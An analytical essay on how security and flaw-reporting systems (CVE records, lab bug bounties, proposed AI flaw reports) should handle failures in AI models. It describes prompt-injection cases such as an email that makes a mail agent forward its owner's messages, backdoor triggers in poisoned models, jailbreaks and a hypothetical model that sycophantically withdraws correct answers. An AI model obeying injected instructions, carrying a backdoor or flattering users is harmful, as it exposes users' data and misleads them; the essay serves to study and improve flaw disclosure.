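Kiro is a programming tool built around an AI agent and made by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two of its CVE records show where the application view is easy to apply and where it is harder.

AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (June 2026) describes an easy case for this view, in which the desktop version of Kiro did not sufficiently restrict where its agent could write files. An attacker's crafted instructions could make the agent write to a file whose contents would run automatically when the user opened a folder. AWS fixed this in version 0.11. Its description didn't need to name a model, and didn't, because properly restricting file writes protects the user from such instructions whichever model the agent uses.

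The harder case is CVE-2026-136267, which AWS published on 25 November 2026. It concerns Kiro Web, where the agent works in a development environment that AWS hosts for the subscriber. AWS labelled the flaw as both OS command injection and CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection. An attacker prepares content that mixes data with markup, the agent repeats it to the user, and Kiro Web handles the mixture improperly. The attacker may then be able to run any command in the subscriber's environment without an account. AWS rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1.

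The attack works only with certain models. AWS gives DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.1, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-coder-next as examples, so there may be others. Yet the record's structured list of affected products contains only Kiro Web, from 18 May to 30 October 2026.

Much of this supports NVIDIA's view. It is normal for a model to repeat text, for example when a programmer asks to see part of a file. The repetition became dangerous because Kiro Web treated some of the repeated text as something other than text. The same models in a plain chat window could not have run a command, because nothing there would have run it. A record against each model would also have alarmed many people who were in no danger. AWS dealt with the problem centrally and told customers they did not need to do anything.

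But the models did make a difference, because AWS would have had no reason to name any if the application were the whole explanation. AWS does not explain in the record why these models were susceptible. Perhaps they copied the markup exactly, while other models altered it or left it out. AWS also does not say how it addressed the flaw. The case for recording the flaw against Kiro Web is strong if AWS corrected the handling of markup, but weaker if it withdrew the models or changed their instructions.

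This flaw does not fit NVIDIA's second question neatly, because the question contrasts an issue unique to one model with an attack that works on all of them. The condition applies to at least five models from four families, and apparently not to the other models available in Kiro Web. A company building its own coding agent on GLM-5 would benefit from knowing this and could learn it from the record's description, but a scanner that matches product names would not connect GLM-5 with the record. The application seems the right place for the identifier, but the record would be more useful if it also listed the models in machine-readable form.

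### Backdoored weights

NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. An attacker can add malicious examples to the training data to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, a code-review model might work normally but approve any code containing the phrase "purple heron". NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE, because the compromise is reproducible and specific to the model, and the poisoned weights are a discrete, trackable object. A company could check whether it has the file and replace it with a clean one. Even so, NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks are often a better remedy.

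A backdoored model also applies its parameters as trained, so NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for jailbreaks can't explain why it treats backdoors differently. The attacker's intent might explain it, but the CVE definition of a vulnerability does not mention how the flaw arose, and most programmers who write an SQL injection flaw do so by accident. Intent would also be hard for a CNA to judge, since it may be unable to tell whether somebody planted a trigger or the model picked it up from odd training data.

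The other reasons can apply to accidents too. For example, version 3.1 of a model might ignore its restrictions whenever a prompt contains a certain rare string, while versions 3.0 and 3.2 do not. The string would make the model reveal other customers' data in any product that holds such data in the context. The flaw would be reproducible and specific to one version, and a deployer would respond as it would to a backdoor, by checking the version and changing it. If the backdoor deserves an identifier, this flaw seems to deserve one too.

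Apple may have provided a real precedent. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, and Spring and colleagues note that Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The flaw received a CVE without anyone having to find a backdoor first. The case is easier than most, though, because Face ID is a security feature and Apple supplies both the model and the product.

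NVIDIA's reasons extend to a reproducible flaw only if changing the model removes it and simple variations do not bring it back. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from software that detects people in images. They identified two widely available models that it would fool, and imagined a CVE for them. A developer could train its model to recognise this shirt, but somebody could then print a different pattern. At the time, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its developers had defended it. The shirt is closer to an exploit than to a vulnerability, and so is a jailbreak prompt that works again after a slight rewording.

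Spring and colleagues thought the hypothetical record would be useful even without a fix. Because it would identify particular models and a particular threat, it could include specific precautions, such as using infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with a printed pattern. They also worried that researchers might share fewer models if a CVE looked like criticism of their work.

NVIDIA's first question would still exclude some flaws that meet these conditions. If a new release of a model flattered users far more than the previous one, the change could be reproducible, specific to that version and fixable, but in most products it would not violate a security property. The second question would exclude general jailbreakability, since all current models of this kind share it.

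Hosted models raise a further difficulty because a lab may change one without giving deployers a new file or version number. The CVE working group identified this problem in August 2024. AWS's record for Kiro Web gets around it by stating the affected versions as a range of dates. A lab could do the same for a model if it tracked which weights it served each day.

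## The view that unsafe model behaviour needs its own reporting channels

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, so it gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw in ChatGPT receives a CVE identifier. The assignment policy that OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", by which OpenAI means failures of behaviour or content, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses. OpenAI asks people to report those through other channels.

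Unlike NVIDIA, OpenAI does not blame the application for a jailbreak. It calls the problem a vulnerability but wants a different team to receive the report. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic divide reports in similar ways.

The policy also generally limits identifiers to software that OpenAI distributes, such as a desktop app, and excludes flaws on its own servers, even ordinary security flaws. A jailbreak of ChatGPT is therefore excluded for both reasons. The CVE Program does not require the server-side exclusion, since its rules allow identifiers for hosted services.

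### What the labs accept and what they pay

Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays outsiders for reporting attacks that have a victim. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, these include changing somebody's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and stealing a model's parameters. The top reward before bonuses is $20,000, for reporting a way to change a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini or Search. Reports of sensitive data leaks earn up to $15,000. Bonuses can raise a payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

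Google seems to reject a prompt injection only when it changes nothing except what the model writes, although SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a prompt injection that Google rewards, in which a calendar invitation makes the victim's assistant do things the victim never intended. Google asks users to report bad content through each product's feedback function, and does not pay for those reports.

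Microsoft makes this distinction explicit in its severity classification for AI systems. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. Microsoft (2024) similarly argued that jailbreaks should have no severity of their own, because a harmful reply that one user sees is a more limited incident than a reply that sets off automated actions. The classification helps staff triage reports, while Microsoft's bounty programmes set the payments.

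Microsoft treats some model-level flaws as security flaws. For example, it rates reconstructing confidential records from a model's training data as Important. It gives context leakage the same rating if an attacker gets a model to reveal another user's confidential input, but revealing the model's hidden instructions is "Not in scope", whatever they contain. The shop's assistant that gives away the date of the next sale would therefore not count. Anthropic also does not intend to prevent Claude from revealing its hidden instructions, and publishes them itself. That is a good reason for a lab to ignore such reports about its own chatbot, but a shop may have put something in the instructions that it does not want to publish. Another CNA has given a CVE identifier to a flaw of this kind, as the record for OpsTree REMS shows.

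OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, alongside its older one for security. OpenAI (2026) mainly wants reports of agents that cause harm, such as when a third party's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak the user's information. The attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts ways to extract its proprietary information or evade account bans. It rejects jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or give information that anyone could find with a search engine. The maximum payment is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

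OpenAI's security bounty pays far more. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base payment of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000.

Anthropic runs its security bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic limits the bounty to infrastructure and code, and asks people to report jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to a separate email address. In July it opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced the programme together with CJS, its draft scale for rating such jailbreaks, and did not mention payment.

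Both companies do pay for some jailbreaks, under tighter conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open from April to June, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the programme's biology questions. The Forum essay describes a similar Anthropic programme that pays up to $35,000. Both companies choose the participants and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The fixed set of questions also lets everybody know in advance what counts as success, which would be unclear in an open programme.

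Sycophancy has no obvious place in any of the paid programmes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI's safety bounty requires a flaw that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm. When a model agrees with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, no attacker is involved, though the user can report the response with a feedback button.

### Reasons for separating the channels

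When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues on the grounds that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A programmer can correct the query behind wiley's search page and be fairly sure that the flaw is gone. If the homework tutor gives away answers inside a story, the lab can train the model to recognise the trick, but the training may change how the model writes other stories, and pupils may find another way to ask. Google prefers its feedback function for a similar reason. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that it records details such as the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

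But labs don't always have to retrain. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and it can adjust how cautious they are. Changing a classifier is much more like a patch, so OpenAI's reason is weaker than it was in 2023. However, a more cautious classifier also blocks more harmless requests, including some from people defending their own systems, whereas most patches, such as correcting wiley's search page, take nothing away from honest users. Somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up, and it isn't obvious that a security engineer should make that decision.

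Judging the reports also requires different expertise. Anyone who knows SQL can check whether wiley's string returns other people's items, but it takes a biologist to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help somebody make a weapon.

Another difficulty is that a prompt may work once and then fail. OpenAI's 50% threshold lets its staff confirm a report after a few attempts, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attacker emails a prompt injection that works 5% of the time to 1,000 people whose assistants read their mail, about 50 of them become victims. A user who tries a jailbreak with the same success rate 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The Forum essay calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes a partial exception in OpenAI's rules for less reliable attacks with a high impact, if the researcher can show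 that the result was not a fluke.

Finally, jailbreak reports could swamp a security team. Bounty programmes already struggle with volume. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Jailbreaks could bring in even more, since anybody with access to a chatbot can look for them and might submit each rewording as a new report. This is a reason to sort reports early, but a lab could do that with a single inbox. OpenAI already has staff from both of its bounties triage the safety reports, and they can move reports between the two programmes.

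### Objections and replies

The main complaint about a lab's own channel is that the lab alone decides what counts. Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" to determine whether a vulnerability exists, and OpenAI keeps discretion over rewards. Defenders of separate channels can reply that suppliers also judge their own products in the CVE Program, but there, someone who disagrees with a supplier about a public flaw can turn to a Root. The labs' safety channels have no Root above them.

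In principle, a researcher could ask a Root to overrule OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks, citing the rule against refusing an identifier solely because of the technology involved. OpenAI could answer that it excludes a type of failure, not a type of technology. The Root would then have to decide whether a jailbreak violates a security policy.

Outsiders also can't see how a lab uses its discretion. The Forum essay found that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average of $250, the minimum payment. The essay favours the explanation that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but it cannot rule out that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI defines success narrowly to save money. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though it had been running for almost three years. These figures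 aren't enough to choose between the explanations without some account of the reports that OpenAI rejected.

Another concern is that a private report to a lab does not reach deployers. If a researcher emails a lab about a jailbreak that also works on the homework tutor, the tutor's developer does not hear about it. (OpenAI's policy on server-side issues can leave deployers equally uninformed about ordinary security flaws.) A lab can reply that it repairs a hosted model for everybody at once, and that publishing a jailbreak before then would help people use it. This is a good reply if the repair takes a day. If it takes months of retraining, the developer would want to know, and could compare the tutor's replies with the answer key in the meantime. The lab could warn deployers about the type of failure without publishing the prompt.

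Separate channels also make it hard to compare labs. A report of a jailbreak that gets a model to write malware goes to a dedicated programme at Anthropic and to the feedback function at Google, and is outside OpenAI's public bounties. Moving all such reports into the CVE list would help less than it seems, because a lab that looked harder for flaws or disclosed more of them would have more entries. A shared severity scale and published counts would help more. Labs could adopt both while keeping their channels separate, and most of these objections are to secrecy rather than to separate channels.

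### A prompt injection that leaks data

Openness would not, however, answer the objection that one report may belong in both channels. Suppose the stranger's email, instead of asking for a limerick, tells the assistant to forward the owner's latest messages to an outside address, and the assistant does so while summarising the inbox. The model has behaved unsafely, and an attacker has obtained confidential data.

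If the assistant were Microsoft's, the severity would depend on what the attacker gained and what the owner had to do. The flaw would be Critical if the assistant summarised new mail automatically, and Important if the attack worked only after the owner clicked on something. Either way, it would be a security vulnerability, and the model's involvement would not move it to the content channel.

If the assistant were OpenAI's, the report would fit the safety bounty, which lists this attack by name. But OpenAI also directs issues that let users reach data beyond their authorised permissions to its security bounty, and a researcher could fairly describe the stranger's email that way. The safety bounty pays at most $7,500, while the security bounty's maximum for a critical flaw is at least $30,000. If the attack worked 30% of the time, it would miss the safety bounty's usual threshold. Microsoft's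 classification has no fixed threshold and takes ease of exploitation into account.

OpenAI's decision about a CVE identifier is separate from its decision about the bounty. The leak compromises confidentiality, so it seems to meet the policy's description of a security vulnerability, although it could also count as a policy bypass. The leak will probably get no identifier under either description if the assistant runs on OpenAI's servers, but it could get one if the flaw is in an app that OpenAI distributes.

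Microsoft's approach handles this case more cleanly because the same facts lead to the same channel, whoever reads the report. But if a researcher showed only that an email could make the assistant write a limerick, Microsoft would assess the report as a content issue, even though the model's susceptibility is the same. The security team might not hear of the problem until somebody used it to steal data.

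## The view that flaws in models should be recorded in their own right

A jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on others, but when a researcher reports it privately to one lab, the other labs are not warned. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws "transferable" and criticize the fact that many researchers report them to only one developer, or to nobody. One remedy is a shared record that identifies the model as the flawed component.

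People who favour this remedy disagree about what kind of record to use. Some want to extend the security catalogues, so that a CVE record could name a model as one now names Metabase. Others think security is too narrow a scope and want a new kind of record that also covers sycophancy, bias and other failures that involve no attacker.

### Extending the security catalogues

The nearest thing to a precedent is CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). The centre, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA sponsors, passes reports of flaws between researchers and suppliers and publishes numbered notes about them. This note, published in January 2025, 45 days after the centre told OpenAI, describes a jailbreak of one named OpenAI model as a vulnerability. The centre's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times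 in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt, stated that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. The answer clearly breached an explicit policy, but that does not make a usage policy a *security* policy.

The centre wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability. It also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who was grateful for the disclosure and said the company works to withstand exploits, including jailbreaks. The spokesperson did not dispute the word "vulnerability" in the quoted statement.

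CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that affect services from several suppliers. One worked on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven of those. Almost identical wording succeeded on all of them, which the centre took as a sign of a systemic weakness in popular AI systems. It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought their reach made an attack more likely.

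DeepSeek concluded that the model had invented the hidden instructions in the example it received, so nothing had leaked. It therefore regarded the case as a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The centre then listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but the same note names DeepSeek among the services on which it works, so readers get contradictory information about whether DeepSeek's model was susceptible. Nobody seems to have disputed that the jailbreak worked, and the argument was about whether that made it a vulnerability.

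Neither note lists a CVE identifier. The argument for assigning them is that the CVE Program's definition already fits models fairly well. Spring and colleagues already regarded a trained model as a product, MITRE accepts weaknesses that come from data, and the CNA rules forbid refusing to assign an identifier solely because of the type of technology. On this view, the only open question is whether a model's refusals are part of a security policy. If a lab trains a model to refuse requests for malware because of what attackers would do with the malware, it seems odd to say that those refusals are not part of one.

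The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that extending the CVE system is the fastest way to get a new standard accepted, because defenders everywhere already use CVE identifiers and the tools built on them. It also supports an information-sharing centre for AI threats, which the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

However, Palo Alto Networks is mainly worried about attacks on data and training, such as poisoned datasets and models with backdoors, and about attacks that extract training data from a model's outputs. It objects that the CVE Program has concentrated on vulnerabilities and left out malicious components. It does not discuss jailbreaks or sycophancy. NVIDIA already accepts that a poisoned model may deserve a CVE, so the two companies disagree less than it first appears.

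European law has adopted some of the same vocabulary. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. In addressing vulnerabilities specific to AI, it mentions "model flaws" alongside data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act does not define the phrase, and Article 15 does not require anyone to publish a record of such flaws. The article supports the idea that the model itself can be vulnerable, but it does not support any particular catalogue of flaws.

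### Flaws beyond security

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) first proposed a separate kind of record in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They admired how security researchers and suppliers cooperate over vulnerabilities, but thought two features of machine learning meant that the process could not be copied directly.

One feature is that people expect a model to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter let through one unwanted email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the supplier should update its training data. A report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is much more useful. So a report about a model usually needs statistical evidence, whereas wiley could prove the hole in the search page with one string. The other feature is that many serious complaints about models, such as bias against a group of people, do not fit the definition of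 a vulnerability.

Cattell and colleagues therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". They judge behaviour against the supplier's own documentation, an extended version of a model card (which describes what a model is for and how well it performs). Under "intent", the supplier states what the system is meant to do, with measurable targets where possible. One of their examples is a malware detector that wrongly flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Under "scope", the supplier lists known problems that it doesn't expect to solve within a year. The same output can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. A biased set of images is a flaw if the company promised images free of demographic bias, but it may not be one in a bare model released for others to build on.

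A reporter submits sample inputs and outputs. The supplier checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. If the supplier rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at data the supplier wants to keep from the reporter. The appeal would address one of the complaints about the labs' own reporting channels, which is that the lab has the last word.

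Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal with 34 authors that turned this into a standard flaw report. The proposal also called for a coordination centre to send each report to everyone affected, from labs to app developers, and delay its publication. In the follow-up, *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built an open-source reporting tool. Their definition of a flaw is close to the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Both cover conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy, but the CVE Program requires a *security* policy, while Longpre and colleagues also accept policies about safety or other undesirable effects.

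That small change greatly affects what counts as a flaw. It also departs from the 2024 proposal, because a policy can be implicit. If a lab publishes a model card with very little detail, a reporter has few claims to contradict, but users may still reasonably expect the model not to abandon a correct answer.

A flaw report contains three things that a CVE record has no standard place for:

- what the model should have done, with the policy or statement that the reporter relies on;
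- how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts;
- harms outside confidentiality, integrity and availability, such as psychological, economic or physical harm.

The tool also has two severity ratings, one for the individual and one for society. Longpre and colleagues added this distinction after academic researchers told them that sycophancy can look minor to each user but become severe at scale.

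Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the tool on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was an early demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. To reach any other organisation, users have to download the report and send it themselves.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an older project run by a US non-profit, has two kinds of entry. According to AVID's *Database*, a report records one concrete occurrence with evidence, and a vulnerability records a recurring failure. In its 2026 relaunch, AVID added 277 reports but paused adding vulnerabilities because, as Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*, the community has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID also no longer treats its own classification, by security, ethics and performance, as the only one, and users can now sort the same reports by several schemes,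 including CVSS scores or a scheme of their own.

Many of the new reports come from existing CVE records. Majumdar singles out three: a flaw in how a program handles file paths, a way around an authorisation check, and a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. All three are in software built around models, which is where the CVE Program's working group thought most issues arise. But AVID also added results from automated tools that test models directly, and those don't clearly fit in the CVE list.

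### Two findings in two kinds of record

An invented example makes the difference clearer. A lab serves a model called Tarn 2. A researcher finds a prompt that gets it to write phishing emails, which the lab trained it to refuse. The prompt works in 62 of 100 attempts and also works on models from two other labs.

| Field | Security record | Flaw report |
|---|---|---|
| Affected model | Tarn 2, 3 March onwards | Tarn 2 through the lab's API, 3 to 9 March, with session identifiers; two other labs' models |
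| Description | A crafted prompt bypasses the model's refusals | The same, plus steps to reproduce it, for the labs only |
| Type | CWE-1039, after careful review | Jailbreak |
| Intended behaviour | No separate field | Refuse to write phishing emails, as the usage policy requires |
| Evidence of frequency | No standard field | 62 successes in 100 attempts |
| Harm | Perhaps integrity | Fraud against people who receive the emails |
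| Severity | One CVSS score | One rating for an individual, one for society |

The jailbreak could go in either record. The security record would reach more people, but the flaw report would give them more information. With 100 attempts, the researcher can be fairly confident that the true success rate is between about 52% and 71%, so a lab that repeats the test after a repair and sees 5% knows that the repair lowered the rate.

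The same researcher then asks 200 factual questions that Tarn 2 answers correctly, and replies to each answer with "I don't think that's right", giving no reason. Tarn 2 withdraws 84 of its answers. The previous release, Tarn 1, withdrew 22 in the same test.

| Field | Security record | Flaw report |
|---|---|---|
| Affected model | Tarn 2, 3 March onwards | Tarn 2 through the lab's API, 3 to 9 March; Tarn 1 for comparison |
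| Description | The model withdraws correct answers when a user objects | The same, with all 200 questions and replies |
| Type | No close CWE entry | Sycophancy |
| Intended behaviour | No separate field | Keep to a correct answer unless the user gives a reason to change it |
| Evidence of frequency | No standard field | 42% of answers, against 11% for Tarn 1 |
| Harm | None of the three in most uses | Users come away with false beliefs |
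| Severity | Nothing for CVSS to rate in most uses | Minor for an individual, possibly severe for society |

A CNA would probably reject the security record, because nobody has broken a security policy. The flaw report would be useful, because it documents a change between two releases that is much too large to be chance. It would be less useful if the researcher had asked 2,000 questions and submitted the 200 that made Tarn 2 look worst. Cattell and colleagues worry about such biased samples, and would let a supplier reject a report on statistical grounds or ask for more data. The researcher could make such a dispute less likely by publishing the method for choosing questions before running the test.

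These two kinds of record are compatible. Longpre and colleagues designed their reports so that software can convert them into the fields a CVE record needs, and they name prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning as suitable cases. A researcher could file one flaw report about Tarn 2's jailbreak, from which a CNA could take whatever fits, while the sycophancy finding would stay in the wider system.

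### Action and duplicates

NVIDIA complains that records against models add nothing anyone can use. That is fair for a record of jailbreakability in general, but not for a record of a particular technique. OpenAI mitigated the technique described in the January note, and the centre reported in April that various suppliers had altered their services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

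A lab can do all of these things, but a deployer has fewer options. The April note contains no advice for deployers, though they may not need any if the lab has repaired a hosted model. A deployer that runs its own copy of a downloadable model is worse off, like the Metabase customers who ran their own servers, because it doesn't get the lab's repair until it installs new weights or adds a filter. A public record could be that deployer's only warning. In the sycophancy example, even a deployer that relies on the lab's servers could act on the report by staying with Tarn 1, if the lab still offers it.

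Duplicates are a more serious problem. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts or outputs, could flood a reporting system. They suggested comparing reports by meaning rather than exact wording. New model releases multiply the entries further. If one jailbreak works on eight services and each supplier releases four models a year, assigning one identifier per model would produce 32 identifiers a year.

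AVID's two kinds of entry suggest a better rule. Each test of each model would be a report, and all the reports about one technique would belong to a single vulnerability. When a lab released Tarn 3, somebody would repeat the test and add the result as another report. The April note has a similar structure, with one number for the whole case, a suffix for each jailbreak, and a status for each supplier. The format could have held the suppliers' information, but 13 of the 14 statuses are "Unknown". The centre received no statement from six of the seven suppliers with entries, and Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is on both lists of affected services.

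Somebody would still have to decide when two prompts are examples of the same technique. Categories that are too narrow would give every rewording its own entry, while categories that are too broad would put all jailbreaks in one entry, and NVIDIA's complaint would then be correct. A reasonable test is whether one repair would stop both prompts, but often only the lab can find that out, and only after trying the repair.

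### Disputes over intended behaviour

The website's search page was clearly not supposed to show wiley other people's items, but it is less clear what a chatbot should do when a user insists on something false. A lab might say that Tarn 2 is meant to be polite and to treat the user as a competent adult, and that backing down is a side effect of both. Cattell and colleagues recognise that a supplier's aims can conflict, so an output that violates one may serve another. They would require the supplier to write down its aims, and the panel would decide the hard cases.

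This gives suppliers a reason to promise little. A lab could describe Tarn 2 as a general text generator with no guarantee of accuracy, and none of its output would then count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues anticipate part of this problem with a "common use" rule. If enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose falls within its scope, whether or not the lab planned for it. Millions of people ask chatbots factual questions, so Tarn 2's lab could not easily exclude that use. But somebody must still set the threshold for common use and decide what counts as good performance, which is close to writing the policy for the lab.

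CNAs can judge implicit security policies because programmers mostly agree about what software should not allow. People agree much less about how a model should behave, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to report involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". This is a good reason for a flaw report to state the intended behaviour and its source, so that readers who reject the standard can still use the measurement.

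A flaw is easier to identify when a lab has trained its model to refuse something, because the training shows how the lab wants the model to behave. Disputes about jailbreaks, such as the one involving DeepSeek, tend to be about what to call the failure.

### Models that change without a version number

A record has to identify the affected model, which is hard when hosted models have no visible version numbers. Outsiders also can't reproduce a flaw once the lab has repaired it. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that CVE identifiers for hosted services were rare for such reasons, though CNAs had issued some.

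Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply. The name "Claude", for instance, could refer to any of several models, with or without extended thinking, used on Anthropic's website, through its API or in another company's product. Most of the 12 systems in the survey ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. The April note gives product names such as "Gemini" and "Grok" without versions, so readers cannot tell from it which models the jailbreaks worked on.

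Dates help, as they did in AWS's record for Kiro Web. But a lab may serve different weights to different users on the same day, for example while it tests a new release. Session identifiers, which Longpre and colleagues include as an optional field, are more precise because the lab can look up the conversation in its logs and find out which model produced it. However, a deployer who reads the record learns nothing from them unless the lab publishes the result. The simplest remedy would be for labs to attach a build number to every reply and change it whenever they change the weights, the hidden instructions or the filters.

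Until they do, outsiders can repeat the test. Cattell and colleagues propose that a reporting system keep the samples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically, since a flaw that disappears in one version may return in a later one. They also want suppliers to add the samples to their training data, but that would make the reruns unreliable, because a model can learn the answers to 200 questions without becoming any less sycophantic. Testers would need new questions of the same kind each time. If Tarn 2 withdrew 42% of its correct answers in March and 12% in April, on new questions of similar difficulty, the lab has almost certainly changed something, even if the model's name is the same.

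## Which model flaws can an attacker directly exploit?

A context leak from the same model can be harmless in one product and disastrous in another. A chat service's context may contain only information its user could already see, whereas a mail assistant's may include a company's unpublished accounts. Since each vulnerability belongs to a particular product, it makes sense to test flaws in specific deployments.

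### A test for one flaw in one deployment

The definitions of a weakness and a vulnerability supply three questions:

- Can an untrusted party trigger the flaw?
- Whose security policy does the flaw break, if anyone's?
- Does harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability follow from the flaw alone, or only through another component?

An untrusted party can be a registered user. The website trusted wiley to search it, but not to read other people's items. The test is whether somebody can use the flaw to get something that the product's rules deny them.

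A security policy must set rules about who may do or see what, so a user's hope that the model will be accurate, however reasonable, is not one. The policy may belong to the lab, the deployer or the person whose data the product handles.

Asking which components the harm depends on helps to locate the vulnerability. If a customer reads a secret in the model's reply, the reply itself is the harm, and no other component had to fail. If an agent follows instructions in a stranger's email and sends out its owner's files, the harm also depends on the product letting the model read the files and send messages. In that case, the vulnerability is in the product as a whole, and the model contributes a weakness. The CVE Program tells CNAs to treat interdependent conditions like these as one vulnerability, so the model and the mail tool would not get separate identifiers.

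A deployment therefore has a vulnerability if an untrusted party can trigger the flaw, break somebody's security policy and cause one of the three harms, with or without help from the product's other parts. It has only a weakness if the flaw could contribute to such harm but another necessary condition is missing. For example, the deployer may have put no secrets in the context, or the harm may require somebody to act on the answer outside the product. CWE's indirect weaknesses, which only make other flaws harder to find or fix, also count as weaknesses here. A flaw that would not contribute to such harm in any realistic use of the deployment, such as a model's tendency to praise bad poems, is neither a vulnerability nor a weakness.

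The word "realistic" needs a limit, because one can imagine a dangerous use for almost any flaw. The CVE Program sets a useful one in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for AI companies that discover vulnerabilities on a large scale. These companies must not assign an identifier to a flaw if untrusted input could reach it only in an installation that is unsupported or "lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". The Program also suggests questions the companies can ask their own models, such as whether an environment that exposes the flaw to untrusted parties is "guaranteed or even likely".

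The CVE Program wrote this rule for flaws that labs find in other software, so it does not cover flaws in the labs' own models. But the same reasoning applies to models, because a model, much like a software library, is a component that many deployers use for different purposes.

The table applies the test to two deployments. The first is a chat service whose model has no tools. The second is an agent that reads its owner's mail and can send messages without asking the owner.

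| Flaw and deployment | Who can trigger it | Whose security policy it breaks | Where the harm comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, chat service | The user | Perhaps the lab's | What the user does with the answer | Weakness; arguably a vulnerability if the refusals control who may use a capability |
| Jailbreak, mail agent | The owner, or a stranger who sends an email | The owner's, if a stranger does it | The agent's tools | Vulnerability if a stranger's email can do it; otherwise a weakness |
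| Context leakage, chat service | The user | The operator's, if the context holds a secret | The reply itself | Vulnerability if there is a secret; otherwise a weakness |
| Context leakage, mail agent | A stranger who sends an email | The owner's | The agent's tools, or any other route out | Vulnerability |
| Sycophancy, chat service | The user, without meaning to | Nobody's | The user's reliance on a wrong answer | Neither in most uses; a weakness if the user relies on it for security work |
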